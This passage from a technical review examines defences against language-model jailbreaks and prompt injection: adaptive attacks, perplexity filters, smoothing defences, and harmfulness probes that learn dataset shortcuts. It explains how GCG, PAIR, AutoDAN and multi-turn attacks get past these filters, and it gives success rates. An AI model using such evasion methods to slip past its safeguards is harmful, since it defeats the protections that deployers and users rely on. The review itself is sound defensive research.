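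### From fixed attacks to adaptive ones

The same has happened to defences for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to defeat 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although most of the original papers had reported near-zero attack success.

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven defences against prompt injection on simulated banking, travel and office tasks, first with fixed attacks and then with six kinds of adaptive attack. For each defence, they recorded the highest attack success rate in each group. Averaged across defences, this rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive attacks on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and about 12.4% and 23.9% on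 Llama-3.1-8B.

Part of the rise is unrelated to the defences. Adaptive attacks take a lot of resources to run, so He and colleagues used only 40 cases for them, compared with 420 for the fixed attacks, and they selected cases in which the undefended model was already vulnerable. The rate for Qwen3-4B with no defence also rose by 11 points. The results for individual defences are therefore more informative than the average.

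| Defence on Qwen3-4B | Highest success, fixed attacks | Highest success, adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| Repeating the user's request after the outside material (sandwiching) | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| Fine-tuning on example injections (MetaSecAlign) | 4.5% | 25.0% |
| A detector trained on known injections (PIGuard) | 5.7% | 50.0% |

PIGuard looked much better than sandwiching under the fixed attacks but much worse under the adaptive ones, which succeeded against it in 20 of 40 cases (50%), compared with 23 with no defence. We would expect this result if PIGuard detects injections by their resemblance to known ones, but success rates alone cannot establish that it does.

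Other tests also show that a defence can do well against fixed attacks and poorly against adaptive ones. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates attacks against each defence, reports that PIGuard cut the success of a fixed attack to 0.0% on every model. Adaptive attacks succeeded at a nontrivial rate against most of the defences that had stopped the fixed attack. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two ways of fine-tuning the model GPT-OSS-20B. The one that did better on fixed tests let through 57.4% of adaptive attacks, compared with 37.0% for the other.

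However, adaptive attacks aren't always strong. In *AutoDojo*, they did worse than the fixed attack in a few cases, mainly against weak defences. An adaptive success rate is therefore best read as a minimum, since a better search might find more attacks that work.

### The attacker's resources

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with resources that most people who try to misuse a chatbot don't have. Their attacker has a great deal of computing power and, in their tests of detectors, also gets the detector's confidence score, which an ordinary user would not normally see.

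Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to find out whether the defences work, not how much effort it takes to break them. They add that if a cluster of ordinary processors can break a defence in 24 hours, the computation required doesn't make it secure. This is a fair answer to anyone who advertises a defence as robust. It's less convincing for a company that mostly faces casual misuse, and they accept that detectors can stop some unsophisticated attacks. Making attacks harder may be worth something even when it doesn't keep a determined attacker out.

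In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) had a small language model make up to ten attempts at each of 300 forbidden requests. This took about four minutes per request on one consumer graphics card. Attack success was between 8 and 40 percentage points higher than with a single prompt from a fixed collection, depending on the defence and the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, two defences had similar attack success rates in the fixed test, 8.0% and 7.0%, but the small model's repeated attempts raised these to 16.3% and 31.3%.

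Most of the gain seems to have come from persistence rather than from reading the replies. On a sample of 100 requests to an undefended Qwen2.5-7B, the fixed prompts succeeded 33 times and the attacker who could read the replies succeeded 72 times. An attacker who knew only that each attempt had failed, and so reworded blindly as in the invented example with the 1% gap, succeeded 70 times. Under the strongest defence, the figures were 11, 48 and 41, in the same order.

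Successful attacks are harder to share than the invented example suggests, at least between models. Bayoumi and colleagues took attacks that had defeated a defended Qwen and tried each one once on Llama behind the same defence. Only 7% worked. The models in these experiments were small, but *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that adaptive attacks clearly outperformed fixed ones on two of Anthropic's far more capable models too.

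### Why passing one kind of test says little about the other

A test for distribution shift, such as leaving a whole dataset out of training and testing on it, measures how often a technique is right on a new sample. A filter that detects 99% of attacks in each of ten new datasets performs very well, but an attacker can still use the 1% it misses. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) presents a detector for new kinds of unsafe input and explicitly makes no claim about attackers who know the detector. It notes that attackers can evade even a detector with a high AUC, because they only have to move one input below one threshold.

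Withstanding an adaptive attack is equally poor evidence that a technique will survive distribution shift. Such a test usually starts from a fixed list of forbidden requests and runs on one version of the model, often in one language. The attack success rate also excludes harmless inputs, so it would not show that a filter had begun to flag everything written in Arabic. If a probe's false-positive rate jumps from 1% to 15% after an update, the probe will probably flag more attacks too, and the lower attack success rate will look like an improvement. Similarly, in the red-team study of Anthropic's models, much of Fable 5's apparent robustness to one kind of adaptive search came from declining to engage.

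Changed conditions and deliberate attack also need different remedies. When Shire and Kim reset the threshold using stored harmless prompts, the false-positive rate returned to about 1% in all nine cases in the first phase of their experiment. Resetting the threshold is enough when an update has only moved the scores, but an attacker can resume the search against the new threshold.

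## Odd or fragile text as a stand-in for an attack: perplexity filters and perturbation defences

In 2023, the best-known automated attack on chatbots added a string of gibberish to a harmful request. Language models assigned these strings very low probability, so perplexity filters could flag them. Changing a few characters usually stopped the strings from working, and perturbation defences rely on this fragility. Neither property makes a request harmful, but both separated that year's automated attacks from most ordinary prompts.

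### Computing perplexity

The perplexity formula has an equivalent form without logarithms, which is easier to work out by hand:

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

Here p₁ is the model's probability for the first token, p₂ is its probability for the second token given the first, and so on up to the last token, t. The table applies the formula to two four-token texts with invented probabilities.

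| Text | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please close the door | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0001 | 10 |
| Please velvet seven close | 0.02 | 0.00001 | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 0.000000000001 | 1,000 |

Perplexity has little to do with what a text means. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports scores from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. "This film is good" scores about 137. Reversing the meaning to "This film is bad" raises the score to about 237, while a typing error, "This film is goodd", raises it to about 1,045.

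The typing error would matter less in a longer text, because perplexity averages over all the tokens. For the same reason, a long ordinary passage can hide a short odd one. Jain and colleagues therefore also tested a windowed filter, which splits the prompt into chunks of ten tokens and flags the prompt if any chunk's perplexity is too high.

The score also depends on which model computes it. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), a paper on recognising machine-written text, reports worse results on multilingual text with GPT-2 than with a model trained on more varied data, and attributes this to GPT-2's heavy focus on English. A filter that uses GPT-2 may therefore treat an ordinary Polish sentence as odd.

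### Why oddness looked like hostility

The gibberish came from a search method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It puts a row of placeholder tokens after the harmful request and keeps swapping them out to make the model more likely to comply. Very few of the possible strings are readable, so the search nearly always ends in gibberish.

Alon and Kamfonas used GCG to generate 1,407 attack prompts and scored them with GPT-2. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, and all were above 200 once prompts that still contained only placeholders were excluded. The best single threshold was 997. Anyone who tested a perplexity filter on these prompts would have seen it detect attackers very well.

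Some evidence suggested that attackers could not easily avoid gibberish. When Jain and colleagues made the search also favour readable strings, the attack soon became no more effective than the plain request. But this was a limitation of the search methods of the time. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, already cite newer attacks that produced natural-looking text and got past perplexity filters.

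Alon and Kamfonas acknowledged that their filter would not be relevant to attacks with the same perplexity as human text, and they found that jailbreaks written by people fell in that range.

Jain and colleagues' results show that their perplexity filter responded to odd text rather than harm. They set its threshold using AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, and the filter let all of those requests through. But it flagged an average of 6% of harmless instructions. Among prompts with no attack string, it was therefore more likely to stop a harmless one than a harmful one.

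Later results depend on the type of attack in the same way. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that perplexity filtering worked extremely well against unreadable attacks on Google's Gemini models but not against readable ones. Among the financial documents in *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), hostile texts had a lower mean perplexity than genuine ones (11.4 compared with 20.1). If attacks have lower perplexity than genuine text, changing the threshold can't fix a filter that flags high perplexity.

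### Harmless text that is merely unusual

Some of Alon and Kamfonas's harmless prompts scored ten times higher in perplexity than the attacks. The high scores came from code, mathematical expressions, misspelled English, words in other languages and very short phrases. A filter that blocks such prompts mostly inconveniences programmers, people who write in a second language and people who type badly.

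Alon and Kamfonas reduced this problem by training a classifier on perplexity and length together. GCG prompts are long because they contain a full request and a suffix, while many of the harmless prompts with extreme perplexity scores were only a few words long. Adding length raised their summary measure from 87.2% to 94.2%. But length is even less related to harm than oddness is, and a harmless prompt full of formulas may be both long and odd.

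The false-positive rate also varies with the scoring model. Jain and colleagues computed perplexity for the same harmless instructions with five chat models. Their windowed filter flagged 2.5% of the instructions with one model and 16% with another. They concluded that dropping one in ten harmless prompts would be untenable, and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences instead of rejecting them.

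### Breaking the attack instead of detecting it

Perturbation defences can stop an attack by damaging it, without having to recognise it. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) tested this on GCG strings that had succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% to Llama 2, both open chat models. Changing a tenth of the characters in a string reduced the success rate to below 1% for some kinds of change.

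SmoothLLM uses this by changing random characters throughout several copies of the prompt, since the attack could be in any part of it. A judge labels the answer to each copy as a jailbreak or not, and SmoothLLM takes the majority vote. With more than six copies and random character swaps, GCG succeeded less than 1% of the time on both models.

Semantic smoothing rewrites the prompt instead of making random changes to it. In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) had the model paraphrase, summarise, translate or otherwise transform the prompt before answering it. In their strongest version, a small trained network chose the transformations. They compared defences on attacks that had worked against the undefended model, including two kinds written in fluent language, PAIR and AutoDAN. In PAIR, one language model writes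 persuasive prompts to use against another, while AutoDAN automatically refines jailbreaks that people have written. The table gives attack success rates on Vicuna and a measure of how well the defended model followed harmless instructions.

| Defence | GCG (gibberish) | PAIR (fluent) | AutoDAN (fluent) | Harmless instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 46.8% |
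| SmoothLLM, swapping characters | 0% | 46% | 56% | 18.7% |
| Paraphrasing once | 20% | 36% | 50% | 29.8% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 10% | 2% | 22.9% |
| Semantic smoothing, strongest version | 2% | 20% | 26% | 44.2% |

SmoothLLM stopped every gibberish attack and about half of the fluent ones. The fragility of GCG strings explains the first result but not the second, since a fictional scenario still makes sense with a few wrong letters. Swapping characters also made the model much worse at following harmless instructions (last column), and a jailbreak is a set of instructions too. SmoothLLM may therefore stop some fluent attacks by making any complicated prompt harder for the model to follow. This would be a clear case of accidental success, but nobody has shown that it is the cause. A test could compare harmful and harmless prompts of the same length and complexity.

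Ji and colleagues also found that the gibberish had some meaning. When Vicuna paraphrased 100 GCG prompts, 83 of the paraphrases contained a recognisable tactic, such as asking for the answer as computer code or a role-play. To check that Vicuna had not invented the paraphrases, they showed people an answer to one GCG prompt, with paraphrases of that prompt and another, and asked which paraphrase matched the answer. People chose correctly 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. If this is right, many of the strings worked roughly as fluent jailbreaks do, and the odd wording was not essential.

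### What the guarantees cover

Some perturbation defences come with a mathematical guarantee, but each proof depends on a condition, usually that attacks have the proxy property. A proof with that condition doesn't cover attacks that lack the property, so the defence could still be working by accident.

Erase-and-check, by Kumar and colleagues, is the simplest case. It runs a safety filter on the prompt and on every shortened version made by removing up to d tokens from the end, and flags the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker adds up to d tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so erase-and-check detects the attack at least as often as the filter detects the plain request.

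The proof is correct and covers every possible string up to the length limit, including fluent ones. Kumar and colleagues report a certified detection rate of 92% with Llama 2 as the filter. They needed no attacks to get this figure, because it is the share of plain AdvBench requests that the filter flagged. The guarantee therefore depends entirely on the filter, and the certified figure is the same whether the filter recognises AdvBench requests by their harmfulness or by their vocabulary.

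If someone disguises the request itself instead of adding to it, no shortened version is the plain harmful request, so the theorem is still true but does not apply. In Ji and colleagues' test, erase-and-check nevertheless did best against fluent attacks, which the theorem gives no reason to expect. A procedure that flags a prompt if any of many versions looks bad will flag more prompts, both harmful and harmless, and Ji and colleagues note that the method has a high false-positive rate.

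SmoothLLM's guarantee rests on a condition that Robey and colleagues call k-instability. An attack string is k-unstable if it fails whenever at least k of its characters change, and works otherwise. Let α be the chance that a single altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. With N copies, the chance that SmoothLLM stops the attack is the chance that at least half of them fail:

Σ (N choose t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)^(N − t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

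With ten copies and α = 0.8, this is 99.4%. With α = 0.2, it is 3.3%. Voting amplifies whatever happens to a typical copy, so it helps only if a typical copy is already harmless. If a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in an attack string, and SmoothLLM changes 24 characters at random, about ten of the changes will fall in the string. That is enough if six changes break the attack. If the attack is instead a story about a fictional chemist, the story is still readable with 24 wrong letters, so α is close to zero and SmoothLLM gives almost no protection.

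The condition does not hold exactly even for gibberish. In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) found that the success rate of attacks fell gradually as the number of changes increased, but did not reach zero. In their fitted curve for GCG on Llama 2, about 4% of attacks still work after six random swaps, and the rate levels off at 1.3%. They propose a weaker condition, under which an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k changes, and estimate ε from test attacks.

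This is more realistic, but ε is now measured on a fixed collection, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra warn that their fitted values may not carry over to other attacks and models. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis meant to cover any smoothing defence, and reports that its own method also works against adaptive attacks. A deployer still has to ask which attacks a guarantee covers and whether people are likely to use others.

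### An audit with predictions written in advance

A high attack success rate shows that a defence has failed but not why, so Pratap and colleagues designed their audit to find the reason. For each of six defences, they wrote down the assumption it relies on, asked whether fluent attacks could satisfy that assumption, and predicted what the data should look like if the attacks did not. They fixed these predictions before inspecting the results.

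The study tested six open models, each with 14 to 35 billion weights, on 100 attack prompts from more than 40 public sources, such as Reddit and GitHub. A separate test spread attacks over four turns of conversation, so that each message looked harmless by itself. The tests produced 13,800 records in total. Without any defence, the single-prompt attacks succeeded 13.33% of the time on average. The next table summarises the predictions and results.

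| Defence | Assumption | Predicted if the assumption fails | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | A few changed characters break the attack | Success at or above the undefended rate | 15.17% success |
| Erase-and-check | The attack is a single span at the end | The same success however much it erases | 13.16% success at all three depths |
| Self-denoised smoothing (a model fills in masked words) | Filling in the gaps removes the attack | The model rebuilds the attack, and results depend on the model | 10.66% success |
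| Semantic smoothing | Rewriting removes the attack but keeps the meaning | Success at or above the undefended rate | 16.00% success |
| Sequential monitor | Suspicion builds up over a conversation | Alarms are rare, late or no better than chance | Flagged 12.1% of successful attacks |
| Perplexity filter | Attacks are odd | Almost no detections at any threshold | No detections in 3,000 records |

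The prediction for self-denoised smoothing was that outcomes would depend on the model, which few results could have contradicted. The prediction for erase-and-check was much easier to contradict. If the attack had been in the last part of the prompt, erasing more of the prompt should have exposed the request underneath. Erasing half of it, about 198 tokens, had the same effect as erasing a tenth. This is good evidence that the attacks were not confined to one span, which a success rate at a single depth could not have provided.

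The perplexity filter caught none of the 3,000 records, but this is less surprising than it sounds. Pratap and colleagues define the attacks they study as fluent text with ordinary perplexity, so the filter was bound to do badly. The 3,000 records also come from only 100 prompts, each counted once for every combination of six models and five thresholds. If one reference model scored every prompt, as the paper's description implies, a prompt that passes at the lowest threshold passes at all of them, and there are only 100 separate results. A filter that caught 3% of such prompts would still have about a 5% chance of missing all 100.

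The audit's filter also differed from Alon and Kamfonas's. Theirs scored the whole prompt with GPT-2 and combined the score with the prompt's length. The audit's version slid a ten-token window along the prompt and compared a ratio with thresholds between 2 and 10. A faithful copy might have flagged a few prompts, but it probably would not have changed the conclusion, since the original filter missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in its own test.

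The test of the sequential monitor also departed from the original. The monitor's designers did not specify how to add up evidence over a conversation, so Pratap and colleagues used a standard statistical rule. The monitor flagged 15.1% of the conversations in which no jailbreak succeeded, a higher rate than for those in which one did. Pratap and colleagues count these alarms as false, but some may have been correct warnings about attacks that failed.

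### Safety that the model supplies

Four of the six models refused all 100 single-prompt attacks without any defence. Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56. Someone who tested a defence on only the four resistant models could have credited it with refusals the models would have made anyway. Their resistance was specific to single-prompt attacks. DeepSeek-r1, one of the four, complied with 75.7% of the attacks spread over several turns, even with the monitor running.

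Pratap and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more than the choice of defence, at least for a given kind of attack. Their best single-turn defence cut mean attack success by only 2.67 points, and 11 of the 30 combinations of model and single-turn defence did worse than the model alone. Attack success rose most on Phi-4, from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM. They suggest that random typing errors disturb the surface features that a model's refusals depend on. If so, more errors should raise attack success further, but they did not test this.

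The perplexity filter's results cast doubt on these differences. It flagged nothing, so attack success should have stayed the same, but the mean fell by 1.8 points. Attack success on Phi-4 fell from 24% to 11%, almost as large a change as the one attributed to SmoothLLM, while on Gemma 4 it rose from 0% to 5%. The paper mentions a secondary heuristic that filtered some records. If this blocked prompts, it could explain the fall but not the rise on Gemma 4, because blocking prompts cannot make attacks succeed more often. Randomness in the models' outputs and mistakes by the judge probably explain much of the variation.

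The reported significance tests don't settle the matter. The rise on Phi-4 under SmoothLLM has a p-value of about 0.03, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time. Pratap and colleagues did not adjust for making 30 comparisons. If we treat the fall under the perplexity filter as 11 successes in 100 attempts, the same test gives a p-value of about 0.016, so the filter, which flagged nothing, appears to have had the more statistically significant effect. The clearest change in the audit is on Granite 4.1, where self-denoised smoothing cut attack success from 56% to 28%, but 43 of the 600 runs with that defence ended in errors.

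A judge's mistakes could also produce an apparent rise. Robey and colleagues noticed that models often reply to a heavily altered prompt by saying it contains unrelated words and symbols, and that several judges count this reply as a jailbreak. Pratap and colleagues used a different judge, which may not have made this mistake. A reader would need to see Phi-4's answers to know.

The audit used public prompts that nobody had adapted to the defences, so it probably understates what a determined attacker could do. The models' refusal training may also have included these prompts, which would make the four resistant models look safer than they are. The audit also did not measure how often the single-turn defences interfere with harmless requests. These limitations do not make the defences' assumptions valid, but they do make the audit stronger evidence about why the defences give little protection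 against fluent attacks than about whether they make models less safe.

### Anomalous does not mean malicious

Network security had a similar problem long before chatbots. An anomaly detector learns the normal activity on a computer or network and raises an alarm when something deviates. Gates and Taylor's *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm* traces the idea to a 1987 paper by the computer scientist Dorothy Denning, who proposed that malicious behaviour could be told apart from normal use. Denning was writing about single computers, and Gates and Taylor object that later researchers applied the same assumptions to whole networks almost unchanged.

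Anomaly detection has the same appeal as perplexity filters. Nobody has to list the attacks in advance, so the detector might catch new ones. But it measures only how unusual something is. An employee who uploads 50 gigabytes at three in the morning may be stealing data or meeting a deadline, and gets the same score either way. Ferragut, Laska and Bridges, in *A new, principled approach to anomaly detection*, complain that the literature has tended to conflate anomalies with malicious events.

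Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why organisations rarely used machine learning to find intrusions, despite years of research. One question they raised was what a given anomaly means. An operator has to answer this before acting on an alarm, and a score for unusualness is not much help. The same is true of a chatbot filter, where the operator cannot tell from a perplexity of 1,200 whether the user is an attacker or has pasted in some code.

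Researchers have since applied perplexity to intrusion detection. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) uses a language model to score each entry in a computer's activity log, given the entries before it, and treats those above a threshold as attacks. Its key assumption, which it states openly, is that attacks leave entries with different vocabulary, syntax and context from normal ones. This is more plausible for logs than for chatbots, because software writes most log entries in fixed formats, while people can type anything into a chat window. Even so, a routine software update could fill the log with entries the model has never seen.

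## Resemblance to training data as a stand-in for harm: harmfulness classifiers

Unlike perplexity filters, harmfulness classifiers (including guard models and probes) are supposed to judge what a prompt asks for. They learn from labelled examples, and the harmful and harmless examples usually come from different sources. The harmful ones may be forbidden requests that researchers wrote for a benchmark, and the harmless ones may be office emails, trivia questions or everyday instructions to a chatbot. The two sets also differ in length, tone, grammar and formatting. A classifier that only recognises which source a text came from will do almost perfectly on more text from the same sources.

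### Malware classifiers that recognised packing

Antivirus researchers met this problem years earlier. Many antivirus products use machine learning to judge a program from its file, without running it. To avoid detection, malware authors pack their programs, which means they compress or encrypt the code and add a routine that restores it when the program runs. Legitimate companies also pack software, to protect it from copying. *When Malware is Packin’ Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) found packing in about 75% of the malicious programs and up to 50% of the harmless ones in files from an antivirus vendor's customers.

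Researchers trained a classifier on 3,956 packed malicious programs and the same number of unpacked harmless ones. It wrongly flagged 2.64% of new harmless programs that were unpacked and 23.40% of those that were packed. The researchers then packed programs themselves with nine different tools, to control which tool went with which label. In one experiment, they used four of the tools for the harmless training programs and the other five for the malicious ones, then reversed the assignment in the test. The classifier's accuracy was between 0.01% and 12.57%, depending on how they had divided the tools, whereas guessing would have given about 50%. The classifier had learned to recognise the tools, so it was usually wrong when the assignment was reversed.

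Using the same mix of packing tools for both classes helped. The classifier wrongly flagged 99.76% of packed harmless programs when the training data contained none, and this rate fell to 16.03% as their share of the training data grew. But the classifier still didn't respond to what the programs did. Packing leaves traces of the original file, such as the headers of compressed archives stored inside it, and in this collection those headers were much more common in harmless programs. When Aghakhani and colleagues left each tool in turn out of the training data and tested on programs packed with it, the false-positive rate was between 5% and 17% for six of the nine tools, but 44%, 47% and 83% for the other three.

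They also wrote their own packing tool, which encrypted the entire program, leaving none of the code visible. A classifier trained on the packed programs was still right 72.67% of the time, largely because the harmless programs in the collection happened to be larger files.

Commercial products had the same weakness. Aghakhani and colleagues packed 613 programs that come with Windows 10 and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus products at once. For 553 of the 613, at least five of the six machine-learning products flagged the file. Researchers often label new training data with such products' verdicts, so a harmless packed program can enter the next training set as malware.

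Removing one proxy may leave a classifier relying on another. *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) reports that even when every program in the data was packed, the most influential features were text strings and fragments of digital certificates, which the malicious programs tended to lack.

### Probes that reacted to the form of a request

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, looked for the same weakness in probes proposed for detecting harmful prompts. They trained simple classifiers on an open language model's final-layer activations at the last token of each prompt. Each training set combined up to 500 prompts from a harmful collection with up to 500 from a harmless one. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same two collections.

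They then tested the probes on datasets outside their training data. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and the harmful ones came from one of two benchmarks. The table gives the range across seven models.

| Test prompts | Accuracy | Drop from the familiar test, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Held out from the training collections | 98.8–100% | |
| Dolly (all harmless) | 79.2–95.2% | 4–21 |
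| HarmBench (all harmful) | 0.0–30.5% | 69–99 |
| AdvBench (all harmful) | 0.4–43.4% | 56–99 |

Wang and colleagues summarise these as drops of 15 to 99 points, but the table shows that nearly all of the decline was on harmful prompts. The probes classified most of these prompts as harmless, and one probe did so for every request in HarmBench.

Some of this collapse may have occurred because scores shifted past a fixed threshold, as they did for Shire and Kim's probes after model updates. An AUC would have shown whether this happened, but Wang and colleagues report only accuracies for these tests.

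To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers first tested a simpler classifier, Naive Bayes, which counts words and short phrases without using a language model. If a word is ten times as common in the harmful collection as in the harmless one, its presence multiplies the odds of harm by ten. On the familiar collections, this method was right 84% to 100% of the time, and usually more than 95%. Vocabulary alone was enough to pass the test, though this doesn't show that the probes relied on it.

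In a more direct experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so that a request for help with making a weapon might become a request for help with making bread. The probes classified between 8% and 37% of these rewritten prompts correctly and called the rest malicious. GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless rewrites to change their sentence form. The results below are for three models on AdvBench and HarmBench.

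| Prompts | Share the probes called malicious |
|---|---|
| Harmful originals | Nearly all |
| Harmless rewrites in the same sentence form | 64–79% |
| The same harmless content, paraphrased | 0–17% |

Most verdicts stay the same when the harm is removed (first row to second), but most change when only the wording of the harmless prompts changes (second row to third). This is good evidence that the probes responded mainly to how a request looked. Testing paraphrased harmful requests, which the table omits, would show how many attacks the probes miss for the same reason.

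The probes were not responding to harm, but it is less certain that they were responding to sentence form. GPT-4o's paraphrases change word choice and tone as well as grammar, and another OpenAI model generated the instructions in Alpaca. The probes may have classified the paraphrases as harmless because they resembled machine-written text.

The probes also classified 40% to 80% of the safe questions in XSTest as malicious, apparently because these questions contain alarming words in innocent senses, such as "killing" a computer process. Probes on the first layer were already 94% to 98% accurate on familiar datasets, but the network has done very little processing by that point, so they are unlikely to be detecting anything as abstract as harm.

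The models themselves did much better than the probes. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them directly whether prompts from four collections were malicious, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to use this understanding. That may be right, but they asked the models only about ordinary benchmark prompts, and two of the four collections are well-known public lists of harmful requests that could have been in the models' training data. Asking about the harmless rewrites would have been a harder test.

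Some detectors classify prompts entirely by their resemblance to stored examples. kNNGuard needs no training. It stores 50 allowed and 50 forbidden prompts, finds the 13 whose activations are closest to those of a new prompt, and takes a vote among their labels. A second score compares the texts themselves. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, found that the method relied on an unstated assumption that prompts would be short. On harmful content, the activation score had an AUC of 0.742 for prompts of up to 256 tokens but only 0.554, barely better than guessing, for those of more than 1,000. Activations change as a text gets longer, so long prompts were not close to any suitable example. Storing long examples as well raised the AUC for long prompts to 0.722, and scoring each prompt in several places raised it to 0.828.

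### Leaving out a whole dataset

Wang and colleagues trained each probe on only two small collections, so a critic could blame the failure on too little data. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, covering harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary text. The usual procedure is to shuffle all the prompts, train on four-fifths of them and test on the rest, repeating this until every prompt has been in a test set. Prompts from every dataset therefore appear in both the training and test sets. Fomin compared this with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains the probe on all but one dataset and tests it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset.

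| Model whose activations the probe read | AUC, shuffled prompts | AUC, leaving one dataset out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

On Llama, when comparing a harmful prompt with a harmless one, the probe rated the harmless prompt as more harmful in 4 in 1,000 pairs in the shuffled test and 88 in 1,000 in the other test. AdvBench and HarmBench are both lists of harmful requests, but when each was left out of training, the probe detected 90.8% of AdvBench and only 42.8% of HarmBench. When Fomin left out both at once, the average fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Leaving out a single dataset can therefore still overstate how well a probe generalizes if a similar dataset remains in the training data.

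The mix of datasets lets a probe label prompts correctly by recognising which dataset they came from, without recognising harm. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, six of the remaining 17 contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones. A separate classifier identified the source dataset from the activations 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. However, one-sided datasets can't fully explain the gap in accuracy between the two procedures, because it was still 12.5 points on five datasets with a real mixture of labels.

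Some of the fall in AUC may come from how it was calculated. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains a new probe for every dataset, and Fomin pooled all their scores before computing one AUC, though the scores may not be on the same scale. The best threshold was 0.01 for some datasets and 0.73 for another, so a harmful prompt from one dataset could rank below a harmless prompt from another even if each probe ranked its own prompts well. The shuffled test has much less of this problem because its probes train on nearly the same data. Such differences would still matter to a company that used one probe with one threshold for all its traffic, but they aren't a failure to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones of the same kind.

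### Whether dataset-dependent features explain the gap

Fomin looked inside the probes with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that converts activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any given text. Ideally each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. A probe trained on these features gives each one a weight, and Fomin measured how far that weight depended on a single dataset. For feature j, the retention is

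r_j = the smallest value of w_j(without dataset i) / w_j(with all datasets), over every dataset i.

A feature has a retention of 0.3 if its weight is 2.0 with all the datasets and falls as low as 0.6 when one dataset is left out. Fomin counted a feature as a dataset shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama and 22 (44%) on Gemma. The share depends heavily on the cutoff, and on Llama it rises from 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

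Fomin tested whether these features cause the fall in AUC by removing them from the probes. Removing all 14 from the Llama probe changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, and removing the 22 from the Gemma probe raised accuracy on unseen datasets by 0.7 points. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap, and a later paper that Fomin co-wrote repeats this.

The result doesn't rule out shortcuts in general. Fomin suggests that other features compensate after the 14 are removed, which is plausible in a probe with many thousands of features. If hundreds of them each carry a little information about the source dataset, removing 14 will make little difference.

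Low retention is also an imperfect sign of a shortcut. Six of the features on Llama depended on Mosscap, a dataset of attempts to extract a secret password from a chatbot. A feature that responded to requests for passwords would lose most of its weight without Mosscap, but it would still respond to a real kind of attack.

Fomin found the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the source dataset and removed them before training the probe. Accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 points, when it should have risen if this information had only been a distraction. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Accuracy changed much more on some individual datasets, rising 21.4 points on one of malicious emails and falling 34.4 points on one of attacks through an agent's tools. Information about source and harm seems to overlap, perhaps because the subject and format of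 a dataset are often part of what makes its prompts dangerous. This would explain why none of the seven standard remedies Fomin tried, such as giving small datasets more weight, came close to closing the gap.

### Refusal language in harmful answers

A training set can also mislead a guard model that checks answers. To train one, developers need both harmful and harmless answers to dangerous questions. They often get the harmless ones from a model with refusal tuning, which mostly refuses, and the harmful ones from a model without it, which complies. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, counted how refusals were labeled in two widely used training sets. In WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labeled "harmful". A guard model could learn from either set that an answer containing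 a refusal is safe, even if dangerous instructions follow.

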